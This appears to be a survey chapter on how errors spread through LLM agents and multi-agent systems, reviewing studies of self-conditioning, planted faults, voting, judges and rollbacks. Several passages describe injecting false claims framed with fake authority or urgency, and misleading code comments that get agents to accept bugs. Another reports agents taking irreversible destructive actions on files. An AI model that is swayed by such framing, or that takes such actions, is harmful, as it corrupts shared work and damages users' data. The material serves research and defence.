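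Engineers also inject faults into the hardware that runs neural networks and into the software of self-driving cars. In a typical hardware test, they flip one bit of a stored number, as a cosmic ray might, and check whether the network still classifies an image correctly. Flipping the last bit usually doesn't affect the classification, but flipping a bit in the exponent can make the number enormously larger. To test driving software, they corrupt a camera image or a steering command in a simulator and record whether the car leaves its lane. Language models exchange most of their information as prose and code, so newer experiments with these models plant wrong answers, faulty programs and false claims.

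### A model's own earlier mistakes

In imitation learning theory, one mistake can make the next more likely by putting the learner in an unfamiliar situation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar effect by planting mistakes in a language model's record of its own answers.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The first models tested had between 4 and 32 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and they had to answer without writing out any working.

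All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model had written 43 instead of 40 and the next number was 5, 48 counted as correct. The decline therefore came from new mistakes, not old ones carried forward.

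Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline in accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Since all of these runs had reached the same turn, the mistakes must have caused the additional decline.

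Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

Larger models handled long contexts better but remained vulnerable to their own mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost always right on turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers planted more errors.

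Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models learn partly from rewards for correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns from the context, so the model may approach each turn more independently. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

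In the traces that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They did not need to, because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context, so they could recompute the total from scratch. An agent that has mistakenly deleted a file or sent a payment may not be able to undo the error by recomputing.

The researchers also tried remedies on ordinary models. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning, but telling the model to check its answers did not eliminate it. In a related test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn, a majority vote among several answers helped only marginally.

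Keeping a running total is much simpler than most work agents do, but Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also caused failures on benchmarks for household tasks, online shopping and general research questions. They present the effect as an observation about 2025 models, and different training might change it.

### One faulty agent in a team

When mistakes come from another agent, the rest have a chance to correct them. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well six existing multi-agent systems coped with one faulty agent. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

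The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its normal job but added mistakes that were hard to notice. In the second, the agent worked normally and a program altered its messages afterwards, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. Altering messages gave the researchers closer control over the number and type of errors.

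The six systems had three kinds of structure. In a *linear* system, the agents form a chain. In a *flat* system, agents exchange messages as equals. In a *hierarchical* system, a higher-level agent directs or judges other agents, and those agents may also talk among themselves. Average performance across programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation fell by 23.7% in the linear systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 5.5% in the hierarchical ones.

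This ranking was the same for both models and both ways of planting errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which could compare several answers to the same subtask. This explanation wouldn't apply to a system in which each lower-level agent did a different part of the job, because the higher-level agent would have no answers to compare. The study also tested only two systems of each kind, and only one linear and one flat system outside programming, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the gap.

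The harm also depended on the task. Scores fell by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in text evaluation and 4.7% in translation. A program with one wrong line may fail its test completely, while a translation with one wrong word can still score well.

In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a coder or a debater. In two systems, the researchers also corrupted the agent that assigned the work. Programming scores then fell further, to 25.3 and 22.0, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 with a faulty worker. These gaps amount to only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents whose role is to follow instructions struggle to recognise bad ones.

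#### When an error is easy to see

Logic errors, such as starting a loop at the wrong number, did more damage than syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. Planted syntax errors barely affected one linear system that ran its code through a compiler, a program that rejects invalid syntax.

A misleading comment could also hide an error. In one example, agents noticed a faulty line when it had no comment but accepted it when a comment next to it claimed the bug had been corrected. According to Huang and colleagues, such comments could mislead all six systems.

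Obvious errors sometimes improved the result. In one case, a second agent sent a program back because of a planted mistake, and the first agent fixed both that mistake and one of its own that nobody had mentioned. In a system where agents debate, altered messages raised the score on text evaluation by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues think that large errors can interrupt repetitive arguments. Three systems also did better in programming when the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because other agents then noticed the errors and requested corrections.

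#### Two ways to recover

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the two weaker structures. The *Challenger* adds to every agent's instructions so that the agent can question the work it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before delivery. The table gives programming scores out of 100 for one linear system.

| Planted fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
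|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With faulty instructions, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. The Challenger alone recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the agents could already recognise many of the errors but had not treated objecting as part of their role.

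Both remedies may work less well against natural errors, because all the agents ran on the same model and would tend to miss the same mistakes.

### How a false claim gains acceptance

Xie and colleagues, whose contagion model appeared in the previous section, also planted false claims in six *frameworks*, ready-made software for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh.

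In the first experiment, the researchers seeded the first agent's system-level instructions with a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. A developer writes these instructions before the agent starts work, and developers generally train models to prioritize them over other text. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it did not count as having adopted it.

The notice reached every agent in five frameworks and an average of 89.2% of the agents in LangChain. Each team had three or four members. In teams connected as a chain, the notice advanced one agent at a time. In stars, the share of agents reached jumped once the hub had accepted the notice, and in meshes the notice reached every agent within three messages. Some teams included a reviewer or tester, but these agents were reading work by others that had already accepted the notice, and they did not reliably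 stop it.

In the two stars, a seed in the hub's instructions gave 100% coverage, while a seed in a worker's instructions gave 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error spreads only if the hub accepts it. Both worker figures are below 25%, the share of a single agent in a team of four, so either the seeded worker often ignored the notice or the figures leave that worker out.

The good results of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems are consistent with this, because their faulty agents were workers, whose errors a higher-level agent could reject. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the central agent was itself wrong and passed its error to all the others.

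Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the false claim had already affected an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. A late correction therefore leaves more work to redo. But the measure counts only what happened before the intervention, so it is not evidence that the agents resisted the correction.

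#### Plain claims and framed claims

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues put the false claim in an ordinary message, as an attacker might if they could not change the developer's instructions. The agents had to analyse a dataset, solve competition mathematics problems with a calculator or look up facts to answer science questions. The researchers ran each combination of framework, task and wording 60 times and counted how often the final output contained the error.

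When they inserted the claim plainly, it succeeded in fewer than 12% of runs in every combination except the mathematics problems in MetaGPT, where it succeeded in 46.7%.

Xie and colleagues then presented the same kind of claim in two other ways:

- **Authority.** Phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" accompanied the claim. It succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.
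- **Urgency.** The message presented the claim as an emergency fix for a security problem that did not exist. It succeeded in 76.7% to 100% of runs, again except in CrewAI.

In CrewAI, both wordings succeeded in 31.7% to 51.7% of runs. They succeeded almost every time in LangGraph, which is also a star, so topology alone does not explain CrewAI's lower rates. CrewAI's hub collects and also checks the workers' contributions, which may account for the difference.

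The first experiment counted agents that adopted the error, while the second counted final outputs that contained it. Comparing the 100% coverage in the first with the near-zero success of plain messages in the second therefore doesn't show how much the developer's instructions add. The comparison between plain and framed messages is sound because both arrived by the same channel and the researchers counted successes the same way.

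These results suggest that a claim's spread depends on how credible it seems to the agent reading it. Agents usually ignored an unsupported claim but accepted similar claims that mentioned company policy. The comment about a corrected bug worked in much the same way, by asserting that someone had already dealt with the problem. The agents had no evidence to justify their trust in either case, since no administrator had verified the claim and nobody had fixed the bug.

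The contagion model gives every link the same probability of passing on a claim, so it leaves out the effect of a claim's apparent authority. An agent that receives the message "the data has moved" may ignore it, then pass it on when the next message adds that an administrator has confirmed it. Errors can also gain authority by accident. If one agent writes a guess into a project plan, the next may treat it as a requirement.

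### Screening messages between agents

Xie and colleagues' message filter sits between the agents and treats every new claim as untrusted until something supports it. It processes each message as follows.

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. If the claim follows from the record, the filter lets it through. If it contradicts the record, the filter returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
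3. The remaining claims are uncertain. The filter's *Speed* mode passes them on with a warning label. *Balanced* first checks those from influential agents, such as the hub, and *Strict* checks all of them. For these checks, the filter consults a knowledge base and a language model.
4. If the sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the filter eventually removes it.

The researchers tested the filter in one framework of each topology and compared it with three other defences. In *self-review*, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A *control-flow guard* checks whether work passes between agents in a permitted order. The table averages the results over all three frameworks and all three wordings of the claim. The number of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, is a rough measure of cost.

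| Defence | Outputs without the error | Usable outputs without the error | Tokens per usable output without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the error out of most outputs, but usually prevented the system from producing a usable result. Counting only infected outputs would have greatly overstated how well they worked.

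The averages also include plain claims, which mostly fail even without a defence. Without the plain claims, the average share of outputs free of the error falls from 32% to about 6% for self-review, and from 89% to 86% for the filter's Speed mode. Rereading its own message evidently does little to help an agent that has already accepted a false framed claim.

The filter was weakest in LangGraph. In Speed mode, it kept 58.3% of outputs free of the error when the claim appealed to authority. When the claim appealed to urgency, each of the three modes kept 76.7% free of it. Strict mode took an average of 218 seconds per usable output without the error, compared with 92 seconds for self-review.

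Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the filter to see which mattered. Detecting the error helped little unless the filter could also block or return claims. Without that ability, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, against 2.2% with no defence, even though the filter still examined every message and the system used almost five times as many tokens.

The filter might give an operator weaker protection in practice. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a company's own records may not cover the claim in question. The tests also included no attackers who adapt to the filter, for example by finding out which claims it cannot check.

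### Errors that shrink along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank on average from one step of a chain to the next, contrary to what the results above might suggest. The errors they studied were *hallucinations*, false or unsupported statements that the models had produced by themselves.

The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, which come from three developers. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored them against reference facts and a language model's judgement. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

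In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what each agent had done with them:

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Kept the hallucination | 21.3% |
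| Made the hallucination weaker | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made the hallucination worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Amplification was therefore uncommon, but a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. Some of the drop in hallucinations came from deleting claims, which leaves fewer chances to be wrong but may also remove something the user needed.

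The fall may also be partly due to the choice of models. In the main results, the average for each position in the chain matches the average for one model, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answer could therefore have scored better because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported statements than the other two models, even without help from the other agents.

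Jamshidi and colleagues also report results for all six orders of the three models. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 therefore did better in last place than in first, where it averaged about 0.42, which is some evidence that seeing earlier answers helps. But the order also affected whether errors shrank. The researchers concluded that later rewriting increased hallucinations when LLaMA came first, followed by GPT-5.3 and then DeepSeek.

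The difference from Xie and colleagues' results may come from what the later agents could know. Photosynthesis and vaccines are well documented, so a second model has probably learned the relevant facts and can recognise a mistake. An agent can't work out from general knowledge whether a company has moved its data. In the programming experiments, the compiler was another source of independent evidence, and syntax errors did little harm.

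A direct test would plant both kinds of error in the same chain and compare how they spread. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors and runs with five and seven agents, but report no results for either.

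## Experiments on checking, voting and restarting

An extra agent can catch another agent's mistake, but it can also misread a message, spoil a correct answer or use part of a shared budget. Researchers test whether extra components remove more errors than they add by giving different systems the same tasks and letting errors arise naturally.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs:

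- **Single agent.** One agent does the whole task.
- **Independent agents.** Several agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Orchestrator.** An orchestrator directs several workers and also checks their results.
- **Debate.** All the agents exchange messages over several rounds to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs workers that can also message one another.

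They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, which makes 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Prompts, tools and the total reasoning budget stayed the same. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, and a team had to share it, so each member had fewer tokens than an agent working alone. Hybrid teams succeeded about as often as single agents (45.2% against 46.6%) but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used more tokens in total. The extra tokens apparently came from messages between agents, which didn't count toward the budget.

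The teams' success rates ranged from 70.0% below the single agent's to 80.8% above it, in relative terms. The largest drop came in PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in the game Minecraft. Single agents completed 56.8% of the tasks and teams of independent agents completed 17.0%, so the teams failed 1.92 times as often (83.0% against 43.2%). The largest gain came in Finance Agent, a set of financial research tasks, where single agents completed 34.9% and teams with an orchestrator completed 63.1%. The teams' failure rate there was 0.57 times the single agent's (36.9% against 65.1%).

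Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task divides into separate parts. In financial research, one worker can read the regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In the crafting task, a single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. When an orchestrator split this task among three agents, one researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all three could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

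The table gives the same ratio for all six benchmarks, calculated from the reported success rates. A value above 1 means the team failed more often than a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single-agent success | Failure ratio, independent agents | Failure ratio, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
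| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

Small departures from 1 may be chance, especially on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where each combination had only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. But on Workbench, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, debate still raised success by 5.6%. The statistical evidence for the threshold is an interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The analysis still shows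 that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better, but this doesn't establish a threshold.

### Two measures called error amplification

Banu's discussion of this study used two other numbers from it, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. The first number cannot mean that independent agents failed 17.2 times as often overall as a single agent, because single agents failed 53% of the time on average and even double that rate would exceed 100%.

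Kim and colleagues use "error amplification" for two quantities. The *task-level* factor, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3, is the ratio of failure rates calculated above. The *trace-level* factor uses the tokens in run records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, as are the 5.1 for hybrids and 7.8 for debate.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest value, even though they do not communicate and the study's classification of errors lists no coordination failures for them. Each design also has a single value for all benchmarks, so the analysis can't fully separate the factor from other differences between the designs. In a regression that included efficiency, overhead and the other measures, the factor had no significant effect on success by itself, though there was some sign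 that it did more harm on tasks where single agents already did well. The task-level ratios are therefore a better guide for an engineer choosing between designs.

The study also counted factual errors, which are closer to what amplification ordinarily means. Agents that checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Checking helped most with forgotten context. Agents omitted something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Communication also created errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrids, whose agents had the most to coordinate.

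### When agents make the same mistakes

A vote removes an error only if enough of the other voters avoid it. Suppose five agents answer a multiple-choice question and two of them are right. The right answer wins with two votes if the other three agents each pick a different wrong answer, but loses three to two if they all pick the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models agree on a wrong answer. It first uses the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public ranking of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a second ranking, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. When two of these models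 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models made matching errors more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made matching errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak voters with strong ones may therefore increase accuracy but reduce the independence that makes voting useful.

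The same problem affects models that grade other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer from another model as correct. They underrated more accurate models because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a hiring market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

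#### A market of identical forecasters

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a group's accuracy. Their agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Each agent saw the current price before trading and bought shares in its preferred answer if its confidence exceeded the price. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards.

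Across four model families, agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. By the formula for the effective number of voters, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the market grew from 5 to 40 agents, while a single agent scored 70.2%. The market was evidently no better than one agent, though given the margins of error it may not have been worse.

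Mixing models lowered the correlation to 0.40, equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters out of ten. Assigning different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, to agents on the same model lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44, which is useful for developers with access to only one model. Debate worked better than a betting market, provided most of the agents were honest. With nine honest agents and one told to mislead, debate reached 74.0%. With one honest agent and nine told to mislead, debate fell to 44.0%, while the betting market scored 59.6%.

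The title refers to training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared two models before and after this training, and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the one with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion, so the training seems to contribute to the problem.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Each question had only two options, so any two agents that were wrong gave the same wrong answer, and wrong votes could not scatter as they did in the five-agent example. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which many models may have learned from the same kinds of text.

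Mixed teams do not always do better on longer tasks either. In a small trial on web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that orchestrated teams of different models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, while mixed debate teams scored 2.0 points higher. Mixing models reduces shared mistakes, but it can also bring in a weaker agent that makes more mistakes of its own.

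#### How much agreement is too much

Whether models' errors count as "correlated" can depend on the baseline chosen for how often independent models would agree. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Each has an accuracy of 50%, so if they were independent, they would be right or wrong together on about half the questions, but they are right or wrong together on all of them. Question difficulty explains all of this extra agreement, even though the models look strongly dependent when compared with a baseline that uses only their accuracy.

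In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with item difficulty added to the baseline. One of them had also worked on the earlier study. They modelled the probability of a correct response as Φ(*aθ* + *d*), where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how strongly the item separates able models from less able ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. The excess agreement shrank considerably and became slightly negative for some pairs.

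The new baseline estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models makes the affected questions look hard instead of showing up as correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, even though these models probably share architectures and training data. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible baseline can explain it without dependence between models. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether models are dependent unless they first decide what should count as ordinary agreement.

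In the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and model family, and the clusters did not match differences in subject knowledge. Jo and colleagues therefore accept that some excess agreement is real and do not conclude that models err independently. For Helm, they consider it an open question whether the excess agreement is real.

Their objection also matters less for predicting whether a vote will fail than for explaining why. A majority vote is wrong when most voters are wrong, whether the question is hard or they learned the same falsehood, so the raw correlation is still relevant to predicting failure. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Adding a different model may help if the agents share a training flaw, but if the question is too hard for every available model, the system needs another source of information.

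### Self-checking and new evidence

An agent that reviews its own answer has the same knowledge and blind spots it had when writing the answer. It may also change a right answer to a wrong one. If a share *p* of the first answers is right, and the review fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*. The review raises accuracy only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

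Begin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers over three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on TruthfulQA and by 12.4 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions. To keep its accuracy from falling below a starting level of 76.4%, the model would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 3.2 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong. At a starting accuracy of 90%, the required ratio would be nine. A review step that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a stronger one unless the reviewer improves as well.

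A separate checker helps to the extent that it can tell right work from wrong. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and a checker approves 95% of its right answers. If the checker shares many of the agent's mistakes and approves 60% of its wrong answers, 86% of approved answers are right. If the checker can instead run a test that only 10% of the wrong answers pass, 97% are right.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 2,518 recorded agent runs on software repairs, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent had noticed it. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, agents noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven.

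Noticing a mistake turned out to be quite different from recovering from it. In software repairs, agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs. In command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. Software repairs come with tests, so an agent can learn of a mistake it missed when a test fails and confirm its repair when the test passes. Without such a test, an agent that notices a problem may not know whether its next attempt has fixed it.

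This explanation agrees with the experiments on planted errors, in which a compiler stopped syntax errors. But the two kinds of task differ in more than their feedback, and mistakes in software repairs may be less likely to make the task fail. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons directional because they rest on smaller samples, and say further analysis is pending. A stronger experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without access to the tests.

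#### Judges that read the whole run

A second model can also read the record of a finished run and look for mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake. On software repairs, which took 28 steps on average, the best model named the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs and the worst in 7.2%. On command-line tasks, the range was 22.7% to 32.3%.

The judges scored much higher at deciding whether a run had failed at all, but they clearly beat a judge that flags every run without reading it only on the biological tasks. The usual score for this, F1, combines the share of flagged runs that had really failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged. The best F1 was 69.9% for software repairs and 88.2% for command-line tasks. Because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the command-line runs in the test had failed, flagging every run would have scored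 about 68% and 86%. On the biological tasks, the best judge scored 80.0%, compared with about 54% for flagging every run.

Training a model specifically as a judge worked better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs with every step labelled right or wrong. They then had it choose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task. The table compares Scout's success rates with those from a single attempt by a strong agent, Claude Opus 4.6, and from selection by a much larger general-purpose model.

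| Benchmark | One attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | Selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Selection by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The 8.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench equals seven or eight of its 89 tasks. Scout may have done best there because most of its training runs were also command-line tasks. On the biological tasks, a field Scout wasn't trained on, selection with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. Unlike a majority vote, selection can succeed when only one attempt is right, but it can't help if every attempt fails.

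Choosing among finished attempts also assumes that the rejected ones do no lasting harm. That holds on a benchmark, where each attempt has its own copy of the files, but an agent that sends a different email in each of three attempts can't take back the two it rejects. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the recorded runs, mostly destructive operations on files and data, and 75% of them were irreversible.

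### Restarting from a saved state

When a check finds an error, the system can try again from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of some or all of its state. Restoring that copy is called a *rollback*. If the system saved the checkpoint after the mistake, the rollback restores the mistake too. Even with an earlier checkpoint, the same model still receives the same instructions and may make the same choice. Like a second vote, a second attempt by the same model helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

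Choosing a checkpoint also requires knowing when the run went wrong. In software repairs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step of the first mistake only 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. An operator who restarted at least three steps before GPT-5.5's guess would therefore return to a point before the mistake in at least about half of the failed runs, but would have to repeat some correct work.

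*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, instead restores the situation just after a mistake and tests whether the agent can repair it. Before the agent acts, the benchmark checks that files, database values and recorded tool outputs match the original. A simulated user then responds to the agent's new actions, since the old replies might not fit them. Replaying a finished run can still give a different result, for example if a command depends on the network.

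#### A correct copy in a changed world

A rollback can restore every saved item exactly and still leave the system in a state it could never have reached by running normally. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe five ways this can happen. They tested for these problems by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent frameworks (1,735 runs in total) and restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. A single run could show more than one problem.

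| Problem after the rollback | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers validating a file, but the file has reverted to a version it never validated | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation reports that the tests passed, but the restored code predates the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
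| The same step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an action that has taken effect | The agent requests a second access credential and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

These shares count runs in which a mismatch affected something that could change the outcome, whether or not the task failed. They also depend on what each framework saves. The one framework that saved a whole virtual computer, including its memory and running programs, showed neither of the first two problems. But repeating a step still gave a different result in about half of its runs, and restoring the saved computer could not undo a change in an outside service.

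The last problem was rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks involved lasting actions outside the test environment. An agent that pays invoices or sends messages would face it more often. If the agent crashes after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the restored agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. If the agent records the payment first, a crash between the two steps leaves an unpaid invoice marked paid.

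Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They tried both acting before saving a record and saving before acting, and interrupted the system between the two steps. The system repeated the action in 90 workflows when it acted first, and skipped it in 93 when it saved first. An interruption at exactly that moment may be uncommon in practice, but changing the order doesn't solve the problem when it happens.

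They recommend mechanisms that involve the outside service. A *transaction* makes the action and its record succeed or fail together. A durable log of completed actions, stored where the rollback can't erase it, lets the restored agent look up what has already happened. A request key can also prevent a duplicate, as long as ordinary software creates and saves it before the first attempt instead of computing it from the model's wording.

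Whether a restart repeats an action also depends on the framework and on how the restart happens. In one test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), an agent charged a customer, and a new process that restored the saved session did not repeat the charge. In another test, the framework LangGraph paused for approval before using a tool, then ran the tool once after the approval. When the researchers resumed the same run a second time with a changed decision, the tool ran again with the old value. They also submitted damaged checkpoints in 40 runs, and the software saved all 40 without reporting an error. The error appeared only when the system next tried to read the checkpoint, which for a backup may be when someone needs it.

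## Studies of errors passed on through training

Restarting an agent from a checkpoint cannot remove an error in the model itself. Such errors come from training, and much training material now comes from other models and from users. A developer may *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on text that an older model wrote, or reward it for answers that users liked. An error in that material can affect everything the model writes, and some of that writing may become training material in turn.

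Errors spread slowly through training because each step requires training another model. Training is also expensive, so most of the experiments below use models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Retraining a model on its own output

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. The simplest example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) in place of a language model. A researcher measures the heights of *n* people and fits a normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and variance. The researcher then draws *n* new heights from that distribution, fits a second distribution to those, and keeps repeating this, so only the first distribution is fitted to real people's heights.

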